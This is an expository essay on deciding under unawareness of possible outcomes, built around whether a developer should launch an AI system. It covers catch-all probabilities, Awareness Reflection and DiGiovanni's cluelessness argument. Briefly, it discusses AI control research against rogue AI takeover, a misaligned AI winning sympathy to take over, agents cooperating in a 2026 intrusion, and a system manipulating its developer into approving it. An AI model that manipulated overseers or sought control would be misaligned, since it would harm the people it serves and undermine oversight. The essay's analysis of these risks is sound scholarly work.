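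She shows that a model with only one unknown can make a sensible person look irrational. Suppose two vaccines have identical scientific descriptions, but someone expects any unknown effect of the first to be good and any unknown effect of the second to be bad. This person prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine, and no vaccine to the second. An economist who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that the person prefers vaccination to no vaccination, and also the reverse.

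In Vierø's model, the utility of the unknown can depend on both the option and the state. This utility is a forecast made before the choice, so a surprise the person expected to be terrible might turn out to be a minor nuisance. Vierø also proposes a test for whether someone has more than one kind of surprise in mind. The person compares two options that lead to the same known consequences in every state except one, where both lead to something new. If the person prefers one option, they must expect different kinds of surprise from the two. The test can't show how many kinds they have in mind.

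This suits the launch decision better. Let the catch-all for launching have a probability of 0.2 and a utility of $m_L$, and let the catch-all for waiting have a probability of 0.1 and a utility of $m_W$. The known result of waiting is still worth 0. Launching is better if

$$4 + 0.2\,m_L > 0.1\,m_W, \quad\text{or}\quad m_L > 0.5\,m_W - 20$$

| Utility of the unknown if the developer waits | Launching is better if its own unknown is worth more than |
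|---|---|
| +10 | −15 |
| 0 | −20 |
| −10 | −25 |
| −30 | −35 |

If both unknowns must have the same utility, as in the earlier model, launching is better when that utility is above −40. A developer who values the unknown at −30 then launches, because launching has an expected utility of −2 and waiting has −3. But suppose she thinks that surprises from launching would be worth −30 on average and surprises from waiting only −5. Launching is still worth −2, but waiting is now worth −0.5, so she should wait. The earlier model can't represent this opinion, which is natural if a launch is hard to reverse.

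If the catch-alls for launching and waiting had the same probability and utility, they would cancel out, and the developer could decide based on the known outcomes alone. Similarly, in Steele and Stefánsson's example, people choosing a pension can ignore the possibility of a meteorite that would destroy every investment.

The drawback of Vierø's more flexible model is that it can justify any ranking of launching and waiting, given suitable values of $m_L$ and $m_W$. The developer therefore needs some basis for choosing those values.

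### Deferring to a more aware self

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she consider what she would think if she knew what the catch-all contained. Someone who is just like her but aware of more possibilities is in a better position to judge, so she has reason to defer to that person. They call the resulting principle Awareness Reflection. Let $P$ be her present probabilities, and let $\mathbf{P}^+$ be the proposition that, once her awareness has grown, her probabilities will be $P^+$. For any $A$ she can already consider, including the catch-all,

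$$P(A \mid \mathbf{P}^+) = P^+(A)$$

She usually won't know what her later probabilities will be. If she is sure that her awareness will grow and can list the probabilities she might end up with, her present probability should be the average of them, weighted by how likely she thinks each is:

$$P(A) = \sum_i P(\mathbf{P}^+_i)\,P^+_i(A)$$

The developer can still expect to change her mind. If she thinks an outside review is equally likely to lead her to give the catch-all a probability of 0.1 or 0.3, her present probability should be 0.2.

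Awareness Reflection also restricts what she can expect to happen after a discovery. In the second row of the table about theft, the catch-all keeps its probability of 0.2 and theft gets another 0.08, so the things missing from her original list have a total probability of 0.28. If she had been certain beforehand that she would end up with these probabilities, she should have given the original catch-all 0.28.

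The formal argument for the principle is that anyone who violates it will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Let $A$ be the claim that a launch would lead to something not on the developer's list. She thinks there is an even chance that the review will leave her with a probability of 0.1 for $A$. On the assumption that it will, she should now give $A$ a probability of 0.1. Suppose she gives it 0.2 instead.

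1. A bookmaker sells her a bet for 0.2 that pays 1 if $A$ is true. He will refund her money if the review doesn't leave her at 0.1. She considers this fair.
2. He also sells her a ticket for 0.05 that pays 0.1 if the review does leave her at 0.1. This is fair too, since she thinks the chance is one half.
3. If the review doesn't leave her at 0.1, she gets her 0.2 back but loses the 0.05 she paid for the ticket.
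4. If it does, she gains 0.05 on the ticket. But she now thinks the first bet is worth only 0.1, so she is willing to sell it back at that price, which loses her 0.1. Overall, she is again down 0.05.

The argument requires her to have a definite probability for each opinion she might come to hold. Steele and Stefánsson accept that she may not have one. In that case, the left-hand side of the first equation is undefined, and the principle only rules out her having a conditional probability that differs from her later one. The principle also applies only if nothing happens to her except that she becomes aware of more. For example, she has no reason to defer to a later self whose judgement drugs have distorted.

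They make a similar argument about preferences. Suppose the developer prefers to launch but predicts that she would prefer to wait if she knew what the catch-all contained. She should then be willing to pay to commit herself to launching before she finds out, which would mean paying to avoid acting on better information.

### Becoming a parent

*Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (Steele and Stefánsson 2022) extends this approach to utilities. If the developer's probabilities for the broad outcomes won't change and she doesn't care which values she ends up with, the utility she gives the catch-all should be the average of the utilities she might give it later.

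Suppose she thinks her more aware self would value the catch-all for launching at −5 with probability 0.6, at +5 with probability 0.2 and at −60 with probability 0.2. The average is −3 + 1 − 12 = −14. This is above the threshold of −20, so launching is better, with an expected utility of 4 − 2.8 = 1.2. If the worst value were −100 instead of −60, the average would be −22 and she should wait.

The philosopher L. A. Paul denies that people can always make such estimates. As Steele and Stefánsson present her view, some experiences teach a person things she couldn't learn any other way, and having a child is a leading example. Paul draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. However much others tell her about colour, she won't fully appreciate what seeing it is like until she leaves the room. Likewise, Paul argues, people without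 children can't assign a value to what being a parent would be like for them. If that experience is important to their decision, they can't use the usual principles of rational choice to make it. They could still choose to become parents to discover what it is like, which Paul calls the revelatory value of the experience.

Steele and Stefánsson agree that the change can be radical and treat it as a growth in awareness. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness that still allows them to function, or realise how much their enjoyment depends on whether the child is sociable. But they think that a person who can't describe these experiences in advance can still estimate their value. Some parents had similar tastes and circumstances to that person's before they had children, and their later judgements are evidence of what that person's would be.

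Paul's objection is strongest where a person's basic values may change. Someone who becomes a parent may be glad partly because parenthood has changed what they care about, and it isn't obvious that their earlier self should defer to their later one. Steele and Stefánsson reply that people should defer only to later selves they regard as more enlightened. This avoids deferring to the wrong self, but people then have to decide which changes are enlightening before knowing what the changes will be.

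They regard Paul's revelatory value as a last resort, because it reduces everything the catch-all might contain to the experience of being surprised. They make the same complaint about Karni and Vierø's interpretation of $u(x)$. The complaint is especially strong for a launch, because most of the consequences would fall on people other than the developer, and her excitement or fear about the unknown is a poor measure of how good or bad the outcome would be for them.

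### Past surprises as evidence

The developer also needs evidence for the catch-all's probability. Grant and Quiggin (2013), in *Inductive reasoning about unawareness*, prove that under the standard logical account of belief and awareness, a player in a game can't believe that there are propositions they are unaware of. They argue that the player can still have inductive support for the claim that such propositions exist. People remember times when they overlooked something. They also see others overlook things that they themselves find obvious, and can infer that they are probably overlooking things too.

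Steele and Stefánsson add that novelty and complexity are signs that a surprise is likely. Novelty is a stronger sign when it is of a kind that has brought surprises before. Similarly, someone who has often overlooked things in decisions above a certain level of complexity should expect to do so again. New technology tends to be both novel and complex. Few people who saw scientists connect computers the size of small houses in the late 1960s foresaw pocket computers with access to much of human knowledge.

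The same record might indicate whether surprises are usually good or bad. According to Steele and Stefánsson, Grant and Quiggin suggest a rule of thumb that unexpected results of interventions in the environment are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer to consider narrower groups of similar decisions. In changes of career, for instance, surprises might be moderately good about as often as moderately bad.

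A launch with few precedents provides little evidence of this kind. We can see how little by using a simple formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If $s$ of $n$ similar decisions led to a surprise, it gives the next one a probability of

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

After 12 surprises in 60 launches, the probability is 13/62, or about 0.21. One more surprise among the 60 would raise it only to about 0.23. With three launches and no surprises, it is 0.2, but one surprise among the three would double it to 0.4. The catch-all would then have to be worth more than −7.5, instead of −20, for launching to be better. With no precedents, the formula gives one half, which reflects only Laplace's assumption that every frequency of surprises is equally likely beforehand.

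The developer also has to decide which launches are similar to hers. There have been many software releases, far fewer releases of advanced AI systems, and perhaps none of a system more capable than its makers. The more novel the system is, the more reason she has to give the catch-all a higher probability, but the less she can learn from earlier surprises about how good or bad the next one will be.

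She must also decide what counts as a surprise. The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face fell under categories already on OpenAI's list, but the way the agents cooperated appears to have been unexpected. If she counts only events outside every listed category, she will find few surprises. If she counts every unexpected detail, nearly all launches will include one, but most of these details won't affect whether the launch was worthwhile. The probability and utility of the catch-all must refer to the same set of events, so she can't combine a low probability from the first count with a mild average utility from the second.

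Even a long record would provide little evidence about the worst surprises, because no one would survive to record a launch that killed everyone. The developer might learn from past cases that surprises are common and usually mild, but the threshold calculation depends on their average value, which a rare disaster could determine.

### Who would be left to judge

Awareness Reflection requires the developer to defer to a more aware version of herself. After some launches, she might be dead, leaving no such version to defer to, or the system might have manipulated her into approving of whatever it had done. If she had been manipulated, she would know more than she does now, but her approval would be no reason to launch. Steele and Stefánsson mention that planetary geoengineering might change a whole society's values in a comparable way, and they exclude such cases from their principle.

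These exclusions could mislead a developer who estimates the utility of the catch-all by imagining how she would look back on the launch. Suppose she would survive nine-tenths of the outcomes in the catch-all, weighted by probability, with her judgement intact, and would value them at −5 on average. Nobody survives the remaining tenth, which is worth −300. If she counts only the outcomes she would survive, she values the catch-all at −5, and launching has an expected utility of 4 − 1 = 3. If she includes the rest, the catch-all is worth −4.5 − 30 = −34.5, and launching has an expected utility of −2.9.

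She can avoid this mistake by imagining an observer who shares her values, knows everything the catch-all contains and is unaffected by the launch. Steele and Stefánsson's procedure allows this, because it only requires her to ask how someone more aware would judge. But the developer can't consult this observer the way a prospective parent can consult actual parents, so she would have to invent the observer's judgements from what she already knows. Awareness Reflection can then make her probabilities and utilities consistent with one another, but it can't supply information she lacks.

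Before the launch, the best substitutes are people who are aware of something she isn't, such as an engineer who has run a similar system at another company or an outside evaluator with a different background. They don't know everything in the catch-all either. But if several of them examined the launch plan independently, and each found a serious possibility that the others had missed, she would have a reason to give the catch-all a higher probability and some examples from which to estimate its utility.

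## Whether the value given to unknown outcomes is arbitrary

An engineer who has run a similar system may expect bad surprises from the launch, while an outside evaluator expects good ones. If both have good reasons, the developer must decide how much weight to give each expectation before she can put a value on the catch-all. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni argues that for some decisions, nothing determines what those weights should be. Any single value would then be arbitrary, and so would a choice based on it.

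DiGiovanni made this argument in a series of four essays in 2025 and restated it in 2026. He is writing for people who judge actions impartially, giving weight to everyone affected, however distant in space or time. Most of the consequences they care about lie in the far future, and the most important ones may be ones nobody has thought of. In his example, someone unaware of the alignment problem (the difficulty of getting a highly capable AI system to pursue its makers' intended goals) might favour speeding up the development of superintelligence to protect humanity from other dangers.

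### Three premises

According to the first premise, the developer has impartial grounds for preferring launching to waiting only if she has reason to expect that an idealised version of herself would give launching the higher expected value. This idealised self has the same evidence but can weigh every possible consequence. The developer doesn't have to know what her idealised self would conclude, but she can't rely on a rule of thumb unless she has reason to think that following it leads to better consequences.

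According to the second premise, her picture of the consequences may be too coarse to give her grounds for expecting the idealised value of launching to be higher than that of waiting, or lower, or the same. DiGiovanni concludes that in that case she shouldn't force a comparison, whether with a precise expected value or an informal best guess.

The third premise is that unawareness makes our picture this coarse for every pair of options we face. If all three premises are true, nobody is justified in preferring any option on the grounds that its total consequences are better. People could still have other reasons for choosing, such as honesty or loyalty to their families.

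### From a single value to a range

DiGiovanni replaces ordinary expected value with what he calls unawareness-inclusive expected value. To calculate it for the launch, the developer would take these steps:

1. List the outcomes she has thought of and add the catch-all.
2. Sketch several more detailed ways each of them could turn out, and give each sketch a value.
3. Collect all the sets of probabilities for these sketches that she has no good reason to reject.
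4. Calculate the expected utility of each option under every one of these sets.

The result is a range. With a probability of 0.2 for the catch-all, the known outcomes contribute 4 to the value of launching. If the catch-all could be worth anything from −100 to +50, launching is worth between

$$4 + 0.2 \times (-100) = -16 \quad \text{and} \quad 4 + 0.2 \times 50 = 14$$

DiGiovanni claims that her evidence and her principles of reasoning don't single out one value in this range. He doesn't think there is a correct value that she would find if she thought for longer.

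He then applies the maximality rule, which counts one option as better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every set of probabilities. Launching has the higher expected utility under some sets and waiting has it under others, so the developer should suspend judgement about which is better.

Two options can have overlapping ranges and still be comparable. Suppose a safeguard would add 1 to the value of launching whatever happened. Launching would then be worth between −15 and 15 with the safeguard, and between −16 and 14 without it. These ranges overlap almost completely, but launching with the safeguard is better under every set of probabilities, so the developer should prefer it to launching without. She still can't say whether it is better than waiting. If she had thought launching and waiting exactly equally good, the extra 1 would have made launching with the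 safeguard better than waiting.

### Why the range might be wide

The endpoints of −100 and +50 are invented, but DiGiovanni gives two main arguments that the real range would be wide for anyone who counts all consequences.

The possibilities people have thought of aren't a representative sample. What occurs to someone depends on their interests, what they read and what the people around them believe. Suppose the developer has listed five considerations in favour of launching and two against, all equally important. If she has found half of each kind, the full list contains ten in favour and four against. But perhaps her enthusiasm for the system has led her to find five of the six considerations in favour and only two of the twelve against. Her list is the same in both cases. To correct for the bias, she would need to know how likely she was to notice each kind. Comparing her list with another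 team's might tell her roughly how many considerations are missing, but not which option they favour.

The other argument is that past discoveries have reversed the case for plans that seemed good. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism (the view that effects on the far future matter most), imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit distant generations. They might have spread Christianity by force, without thinking of encouraging science. DiGiovanni adds that early warnings about the dangers of AI looked clearly beneficial, but may have helped inspire people to found the companies now building it.

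Other discoveries have changed the scale of the problem. Someone who sets out to reduce poverty may learn that farmed animals outnumber people, then that wild animals outnumber farmed ones, and then that future beings could outnumber them all.

These examples are striking, but they are also selective, because people remember reversals better than plans that kept looking good. The writer Brian Tomasik suggests that an altruist in 1800 could have guessed correctly that peace, wisdom and philosophical reflection were worth promoting. DiGiovanni replies that this shows only that such a plan can benefit people over two centuries, through fairly familiar social and economic processes. Tomasik's example is weak evidence about the whole future, but it could encourage a developer concerned with the next two centuries.

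### A case study of AI control

DiGiovanni applies his method to research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from doing serious damage even if they have harmful goals. He divides the long-term future into four possibilities. The value of the research, compared with doing nothing, is the change it makes to the probability of each future $h$, multiplied by the value of that future and added up:

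$$\sum_h \Delta p(h)\,V(h)$$

He gives the following ranges, which he calls wild guesses.

| Future | Change in probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI gains lasting control and colonises space | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent people do so | −0.005 to 0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent people do so | Whatever makes the changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Anything else | −0.021 to 0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

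In one calculation, the research makes rogue AI 0.02 less likely, benevolent control 0.01 more likely and malevolent control 0.001 more likely. The remaining 0.009 goes to "anything else", which he values here at 0. If rogue AI is worth 0.7, benevolent control 2 and malevolent control −0.2, the total is

$$-0.02 \times 0.7 + 0.01 \times 2 + 0.001 \times (-0.2) = 0.0058$$

If benevolent control is worth only 0.2, the total is −0.0122. The research is worthwhile only if that future is worth more than 1.42, and DiGiovanni sees no way to establish that it is. The people in control might, for example, be less cooperative than AI systems would have been, or less willing to reconsider their values.

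He makes two more comparisons, in which the values of the futures stay the same and the effects of the research change.

| What differs between the two estimates | Favourable estimate | Unfavourable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent control is worth 2 or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research lowers or raises the probability of rogue AI by 0.005 | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The research raises the probability of benevolent control by 0.002 or 0.0004 | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

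DiGiovanni therefore distinguishes two kinds of robustness, and a plan can have either one without the other. Outcome robustness means that the intended result would be good overall, and implementation robustness means that the plan would bring about that result without causing too much else.

He chose ranges wide enough to include successes and failures, so it isn't surprising that the totals can be positive or negative. The case study shows how suspension of judgement follows from such ranges, but the ranges need independent support. One reader questioned a similar scenario of his, in which a campaign for the welfare of digital minds wins sympathy for a misaligned AI and helps it take over. The reader found this far-fetched and argued that if people have looked hard for more plausible ways the campaign could backfire and found none, that is evidence that there are few. This seems right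 unless the people looking had a strong reason to miss them. A developer whose critics have thoroughly searched the launch plan for problems can therefore justify a narrower range than one who searched it alone.

### Whether the unknowns cancel out

Several critics reply that if we have no idea whether the unknown outcomes are good or bad, we should treat their average value as zero. Launching would then be worth 4, and the developer could go ahead.

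DiGiovanni accepts that this would work if she had exactly as much reason to expect each positive value as the corresponding negative one. But she usually has some evidence on both sides. New technologies have often had unforeseen harmful effects, which is a reason for pessimism. But people may notice the dangers of acting more readily than the dangers of doing nothing, in which case her list is already too pessimistic. It would be a coincidence if these reasons balanced exactly. Even if they did, each discovery, such as the possibility of theft, would give her new evidence about what else she had missed and could upset the balance.

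A critic told DiGiovanni that evidence of bias was good news, because people could use it to correct their estimates. He answered that the evidence points in several directions and doesn't determine what the overall correction should be.

But the developer can prefer launching even if the unknowns don't cancel exactly. With these probabilities, launching is better whenever the catch-all is worth more than −20. If she could show that its value lies between −15 and +15, launching would be worth between 1 and 7, and she wouldn't need to choose a single number for the catch-all. The dispute is therefore about how wide the range is compared with the margin that the known outcomes provide.

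In a related argument against longtermism, unawareness is "determinative" when an action's desirability depends essentially on possibilities the person isn't aware of. In the launch example, unawareness is determinative if the catch-all could be worth anything from −100 to +50, but not if its value lies between −15 and +15. The argument uses the example of a donor deciding whether to support solar geoengineering. The value of her support depends on effects that may last for millennia, such as changes in the risk of war or human extinction, and she can't trace most of them.

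Greaves and MacAskill respond to the problem of unawareness by comparing a coarse picture of the future to an ordinary lack of information. Either can lead someone to make a choice they would not have made with more knowledge, but whether a choice is rational depends on what the person believes at the time. They also suggest representing the unknown possibilities with a catch-all that has its own probability and utility.

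The argument from determinative unawareness replies that Greaves and MacAskill don't explain where the utility of the catch-all should come from. We would usually base it on a record of how similar decisions turned out, but nobody has such a record for effects on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill are right that a decision can be rational even if later discoveries would have changed it, but that doesn't help someone who has no reasonable estimate to act on.

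They also doubt that the range is wide enough to matter. In 2021 they wrote that every probability assignment in a reasonable set implies that work to reduce AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how easily such work could do harm.

### Whether probabilities must be exact

The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that a rational person's probabilities must be sharp, meaning that each is a single number. Suppose the developer's probability for some claim $H$ is a range from 0.1 to 0.8. She knows that someone will offer her two bets, one immediately after the other.

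| | If $H$ is true | If $H$ is false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Second bet | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both bets | +$5 | +$5 | $5 |

Each bet might have a positive or negative expected value, so the maximality rule allows her to decline the first and then the second. But together they would have given her $5 for certain. With any sharp probability, she would think at least one bet worth taking, because their expected values add up to $5.

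She could avoid the mistake by judging whole plans. Accepting both bets is better than declining both under every set of probabilities, so she can rule out declining both. Elga objects that if she has declined the first bet, she must now accept the second, while someone with the same beliefs who was never offered the first is free to refuse. DiGiovanni replies to arguments of this kind that when people can't compare two options, they are free to pick the one that avoids a sure loss. He finds his own first premise much more plausible than the assumption that past or forgone options can't matter.

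Even if Elga is right, the developer learns only that she should assign some exact value to the catch-all. Launching is worth 2 if that value is −10, and −2 if it is −30. The argument about bets gives her no reason to choose one value over the other.

She might average the endpoints −100 and +50 to get −25, which makes launching worth −1, so she waits. But if she raised the upper endpoint to +70, the average would be −15, launching would be worth 1, and she would launch. DiGiovanni concedes that the endpoints of a range are also arbitrary, but here moving the upper endpoint to +70 doesn't change his verdict, because launching could still be either better or worse than waiting.

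### Degrees of support and mixed options

His verdict does depend on the endpoints when they are close to the threshold. If the catch-all is worth between −19 and +50, launching is worth between 0.2 and 14, so it is better than waiting. If the lower endpoint drops slightly, to −21, launching is worth between −0.2 and 14, so the developer loses all her justification for launching and must suspend judgement.

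Magnus Vinding raised this kind of objection in an essay for a competition in August 2026. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible, had invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. PhilEvents' *CFP* advertised a prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* that the competition drew 76 essays, that the judges had not significantly changed their minds, and that they did not award this prize. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and another, Jesse Clifton, had contributed ideas to the argument.

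Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that support for an option should come in degrees. One of his measures takes the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges and divides it by the sum of their half-widths:

$$\frac{\text{midpoint}_A - \text{midpoint}_B}{\text{half-width}_A + \text{half-width}_B}$$

When the lower endpoint of the catch-all moves from −19 to −21, this measure of support for launching falls only from 1.03 to 0.97. In one of DiGiovanni's own examples, a plan moves ten percentage points of probability from rogue AI to benevolent human control, and one point from rogue AI to malevolent human control. He values rogue AI at 40 to 65, benevolent human control at 70 to 75 and malevolent human control at 0 to 30, so the plan is worth between −0.15 and 3.4. Under the maximality rule we must suspend judgement about the plan, but it has strong support on Vinding's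 measure, at 0.92.

According to Aldred and Tremlett, the third judge, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, objected that whether to prefer one option to another seems to be a yes-or-no question. Clifton thought that the edges of real ranges are too vague for anyone to calculate even a degree of support. The original launch example supports Clifton's worry, since launching scores −0.07 if the catch-all could be worth up to +50, but +0.06 if it could be worth up to +70. Vinding's proposal is therefore more useful when nearly all of the range favours one option than when the range is wide in both directions.

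Elliott Thornley won first prize with an argument that some preferences are justified even if DiGiovanni is right about ranges. Suppose the developer could release the system to half its users and would learn nothing from doing so. This limited release would have half the value of a full launch, minus 1 for the trouble of running two versions, which puts its value between −9 and 6. Compared with either launching or waiting, it is better under some sets of probabilities and worse under others. But it is never the best of the three options, because a full launch is better if launching has a positive value, and waiting is better otherwise.

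She could also toss a coin to decide between launching and waiting. The coin toss has half the expected utility of launching, so its expected utility is 1 higher than that of the limited release under every set of probabilities. She is therefore justified in preferring the coin toss to the limited release, which contradicts the conclusion that no such preference is ever justified.

Clifton called this a really neat argument, but it doesn't settle whether the developer should launch. Launching and waiting are each the best option under some set of probabilities, so the argument rules out neither. He also doubted that people could identify such options in practice, and pointed out that an option may be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another.

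### Everyday choices and where the line falls

People eat sandwiches without suspending judgement, even though no one can list every possible consequence of doing so. Michael Dickens, whose essay Aldred and Tremlett include in the judges' shortlist, argues that we can dismiss unknown consequences in such cases without a full theory of why we can, and that we can do the same when we judge what is best for everyone. He also points to superforecasters, who predict political events successfully even though each year's politics is in some ways unprecedented.

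DiGiovanni says the difference is one of degree. People understand how sandwiches affect the body and have a long record of eating them safely, but they have neither kind of evidence about what is best for everyone who will ever live. He thinks forecasters' success is relevant, but they predict fairly familiar events over a few years, and they don't have to judge whether those events are good for the universe.

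If the difference is one of degree, there must be a point at which a picture of the consequences becomes too coarse to use. In Jim Buhler's shortlisted story, "The train to Arbitraryland", passengers try to get off a train before it reaches that point. At the first stop, they must decide whether to press a button that is certain to cause human extinction. At the next, they can stop a hostile superintelligence from trying to kill everyone. There is a small chance that stopping it would do harm, because people who survived the attempt might have become more careful and avoided later disasters. Further along the line, they can try to persuade the American government to take nuclear risks more seriously, which might instead make it more willing to retaliate. Buhler argues that a preference is surely justified at the first stop, so DiGiovanni needs to show that every choice people really face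 lies beyond the point where the picture becomes too coarse.

DiGiovanni's criterion is that a picture is too coarse when the comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In the launch example, the question is whether the developer has a good reason to exclude values below −20 for the catch-all. The criterion is clear enough to apply to one decision at a time, but it doesn't establish in advance that every decision will fail it.

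### Reasons that need no full valuation

Some critics think the developer can have a good reason to launch without assigning a value to everything the launch might lead to. For instance, perhaps she should follow her hunches about the overall effects of launches if they are even slightly better than chance. One entrant in the competition observed that mathematicians can often sense that a conjecture is true before they know how to prove it.

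DiGiovanni wants evidence that such hunches track the truth, though he doesn't demand a rigorous proof. Mathematicians can test their hunches because they eventually learn whether many of their conjectures were true, but nobody learns whether a launch was good for the whole future. Even hunches that are right more often than not may not be reliable enough to act on. Suppose the developer's hunches in favour of launching are right six times in ten. If good launches are worth 5 on average and bad ones −10, following these hunches has an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1.

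Another approach, called bracketing, is to set aside the consequences we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. An entrant writing as Impartial Partially, who also shared second place, defended a version that compares options person by person. In this version, one option is preferable to another if it is better for someone and, as far as we can tell, worse for no one. If the launch would cure a known patient and its effect on everyone else is unclear, that patient's interest is a reason to launch.

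DiGiovanni praised the essay but doubted that the most plausible versions of bracketing would give practical guidance. A launch is likely to be good for some future people and bad for others, and we would still have no way to weigh their interests against each other. He also pointed out that people can group consequences in different ways and reach opposite conclusions, so defenders of bracketing need to explain why one grouping is correct.

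Toby Crisford's shortlisted essay recommends ignoring unawareness for practical reasons. Suppose a box holds 100 balls, each red or blue, and the first 99 drawn are red. If every combination of colours was equally likely at the start, the last ball still has an even chance of being blue. If simpler patterns were more likely, the last ball is almost certainly red. Crisford suggests that a gambler who can't tell which assumption is correct should adopt the second, because experience can help only under that assumption. Likewise, people could assume that the difference between two available actions is usually modest, so that speculative arguments about enormous effects hardly change their estimates.

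The gambler has little to lose, because a bet on red at even odds is still fair if the first assumption is correct. But if the developer assumes that unknown effects are modest when the catch-all is really worth −100, she accepts an expected loss of 16. The assumption would make her decision easier, but that isn't a reason to take the risk.

### A developer with nearer concerns

One entrant objected to DiGiovanni's idea of impartiality, arguing that an impartial judge has to be competent and unbiased but doesn't have to consider every consequence of a ruling until the end of time. A commenter replied that the overall effects of their actions were what they cared about. Both can be right, because DiGiovanni's argument is aimed at people who care about those effects, as the commenter does. Many developers may instead care mainly about the next few decades, or about people now alive.

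They still need a way to compare outcomes. A judge quoted in *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* said that any plausible moral view must favour saving two drowning children over one, other things being equal. It is difficult to explain how such comparisons work without reintroducing cluelessness.

A developer who considers only near-term effects can set aside much of what makes DiGiovanni's ranges so wide, such as the value of space colonisation. For a routine update to a familiar product, she may also have the two kinds of evidence that he accepts in everyday life, an understanding of how the product works and a record of similar releases. But he warns that a short time horizon isn't enough to make outcomes foreseeable. If AI greatly speeds up technological change, the next decade could contain as many unfamiliar developments as a century once did, and its results would be about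 as hard to foresee as the year 2000 was in 1900.

Suppose the figures in the launch table count only people now alive, and the catch-all still has a probability of 0.2. As in the earlier calculation, surprises that leave people alive are worth −5 on average, and one that kills everyone is worth −300. If $d$ is the probability that a surprise kills everyone, the catch-all is worth

$$-5(1-d) - 300d = -5 - 295d$$

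This is above −20 if $d$ is below about 0.05. If the developer can justify a range for $d$ of 0.01 to 0.04, launching is worth between 0.6 and 2.4, so she can prefer to launch without settling on an exact value for $d$. If she can't rule out 0.1, launching might be worth −2.9, and even a developer who cares only about people now alive has to suspend judgement.

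## Choosing without a value for the unknown

A developer who suspends judgement about whether launching is better than waiting still has to do one or the other. Several decision rules are meant to let her choose without assigning a value to the outcomes missing from her list. Some compare only the best or worst outcomes of each option, and others have her avoid the option she understands least. She may also be able to make part of the decision now and the rest later, when she knows more.

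### Worst cases and largest regrets

Maximin selects the option with the best worst case. If $S$ is the set of listed states, it solves

$$\max_{a}\ \min_{s \in S}\ U(a,s)$$

As Dominitz and Manski recount, Savage thought this too pessimistic and in 1951 suggested minimax regret instead. An option's regret is its shortfall from the best option in the same state, and the rule keeps the largest regret as small as possible:

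$$\min_{a}\ \max_{s \in S}\ \Big[\max_{b} U(b,s) - U(a,s)\Big]$$

In the original launch table, both rules recommend waiting.

| | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | −30 | 30, if launching does harm |
| Wait | 0 | 10, if launching would have brought the benefit |

Both rules use only the listed states, and an unlikely state counts as much as a likely one. Adding a state cannot raise an option's lowest payoff or reduce its largest regret, so a developer with a short list will underestimate how badly each option could turn out.

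Suppose she now allows for unforeseen consequences, which could be as bad as −1,000 whether she launches or waits, but never better than 0. The lowest payoff is then −1,000 for both options, so they tie under maximin. The largest regret from launching is 1,000, which occurs if launching yields −1,000 and waiting would have yielded 0. The largest regret from waiting is 1,010, which occurs if waiting yields −1,000 and launching would have yielded 10. Launching has the smaller maximum regret, so she should now launch under minimax regret.

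That recommendation is sensitive to the limits assumed for unforeseen consequences. If those consequences could also be as good as +50 under either option, both options have a largest regret of 1,050 and the rule ranks them equally. If there is no limit to how bad the consequences could be, both options have a lowest payoff of minus infinity and an infinite largest regret, so neither rule can rank the options. To get a ranking, the developer has to set limits on the unknown, and she has no more basis for those than for an average.

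### Paying to avoid what one doesn't understand

*A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz, 2018) describes an oil trader who is considering buying $1 million of oil futures. She can think of only two things that might affect the price, peace or war in the Middle East, and either could lead to a wide range of prices. She understands a bet on a racehorse much better, because she is sure the horse will win if it has recovered from tendinitis and lose if it hasn't.

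The trader would rather have $100 if the horse wins than $100 if the futures pay more than $1.1 million. She would also rather have $100 if the horse loses than $100 if the futures pay $1.1 million or less. No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, just as none fits the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. Ellsberg's subjects avoid unknown odds, whereas the trader avoids an investment whose results the states on her list don't determine.

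Walker and Dietz call this ignorance aversion. An ignorance-averse person prefers an option she understands to one she understands less well, even if the expected payoffs are equal. In their model, she values an option $a$ at

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\; u\big(E_s[\varphi(\text{payoff of } a)]\big)$$

For each state $s$, she applies the function $\varphi$ to the payoffs the option might have there, averages the results, and converts the average back with the function $u$. She then weights the states by probability as usual. She is ignorance averse if she dislikes uncertainty she can't explain more than she dislikes ordinary risk. Walker and Dietz prove that this holds exactly when $u$ is convex, meaning that its slope never falls as the average rises.

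For the launch, suppose $\varphi$ doubles losses and leaves gains alone, while $u$ halves any negative average, so a payoff she is certain of keeps its value. Let the catch-all have a probability of 0.2 and be worth +50 or −70 with equal probability. Its ordinary average is −10, which makes launching worth 4 − 2 = 2. Its adjusted average is 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 140 = −45, which $u$ converts to −22.5. Launching is then worth 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, so she waits. She would give up as much as 2.5 to exchange her uncertainty about the launch for a lottery with the same payoffs and known odds.

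This rule still needs a value for the unknown. Walker and Dietz assume that payoffs lie within fixed limits and that the person has probabilities for them in every state. Ignorance aversion only adjusts the result, and the adjustment also applies to waiting. If waiting has a catch-all with the same probability and payoffs, it is worth −4.5 and launching is better by 4, the same margin as if she had ignored the unknown.

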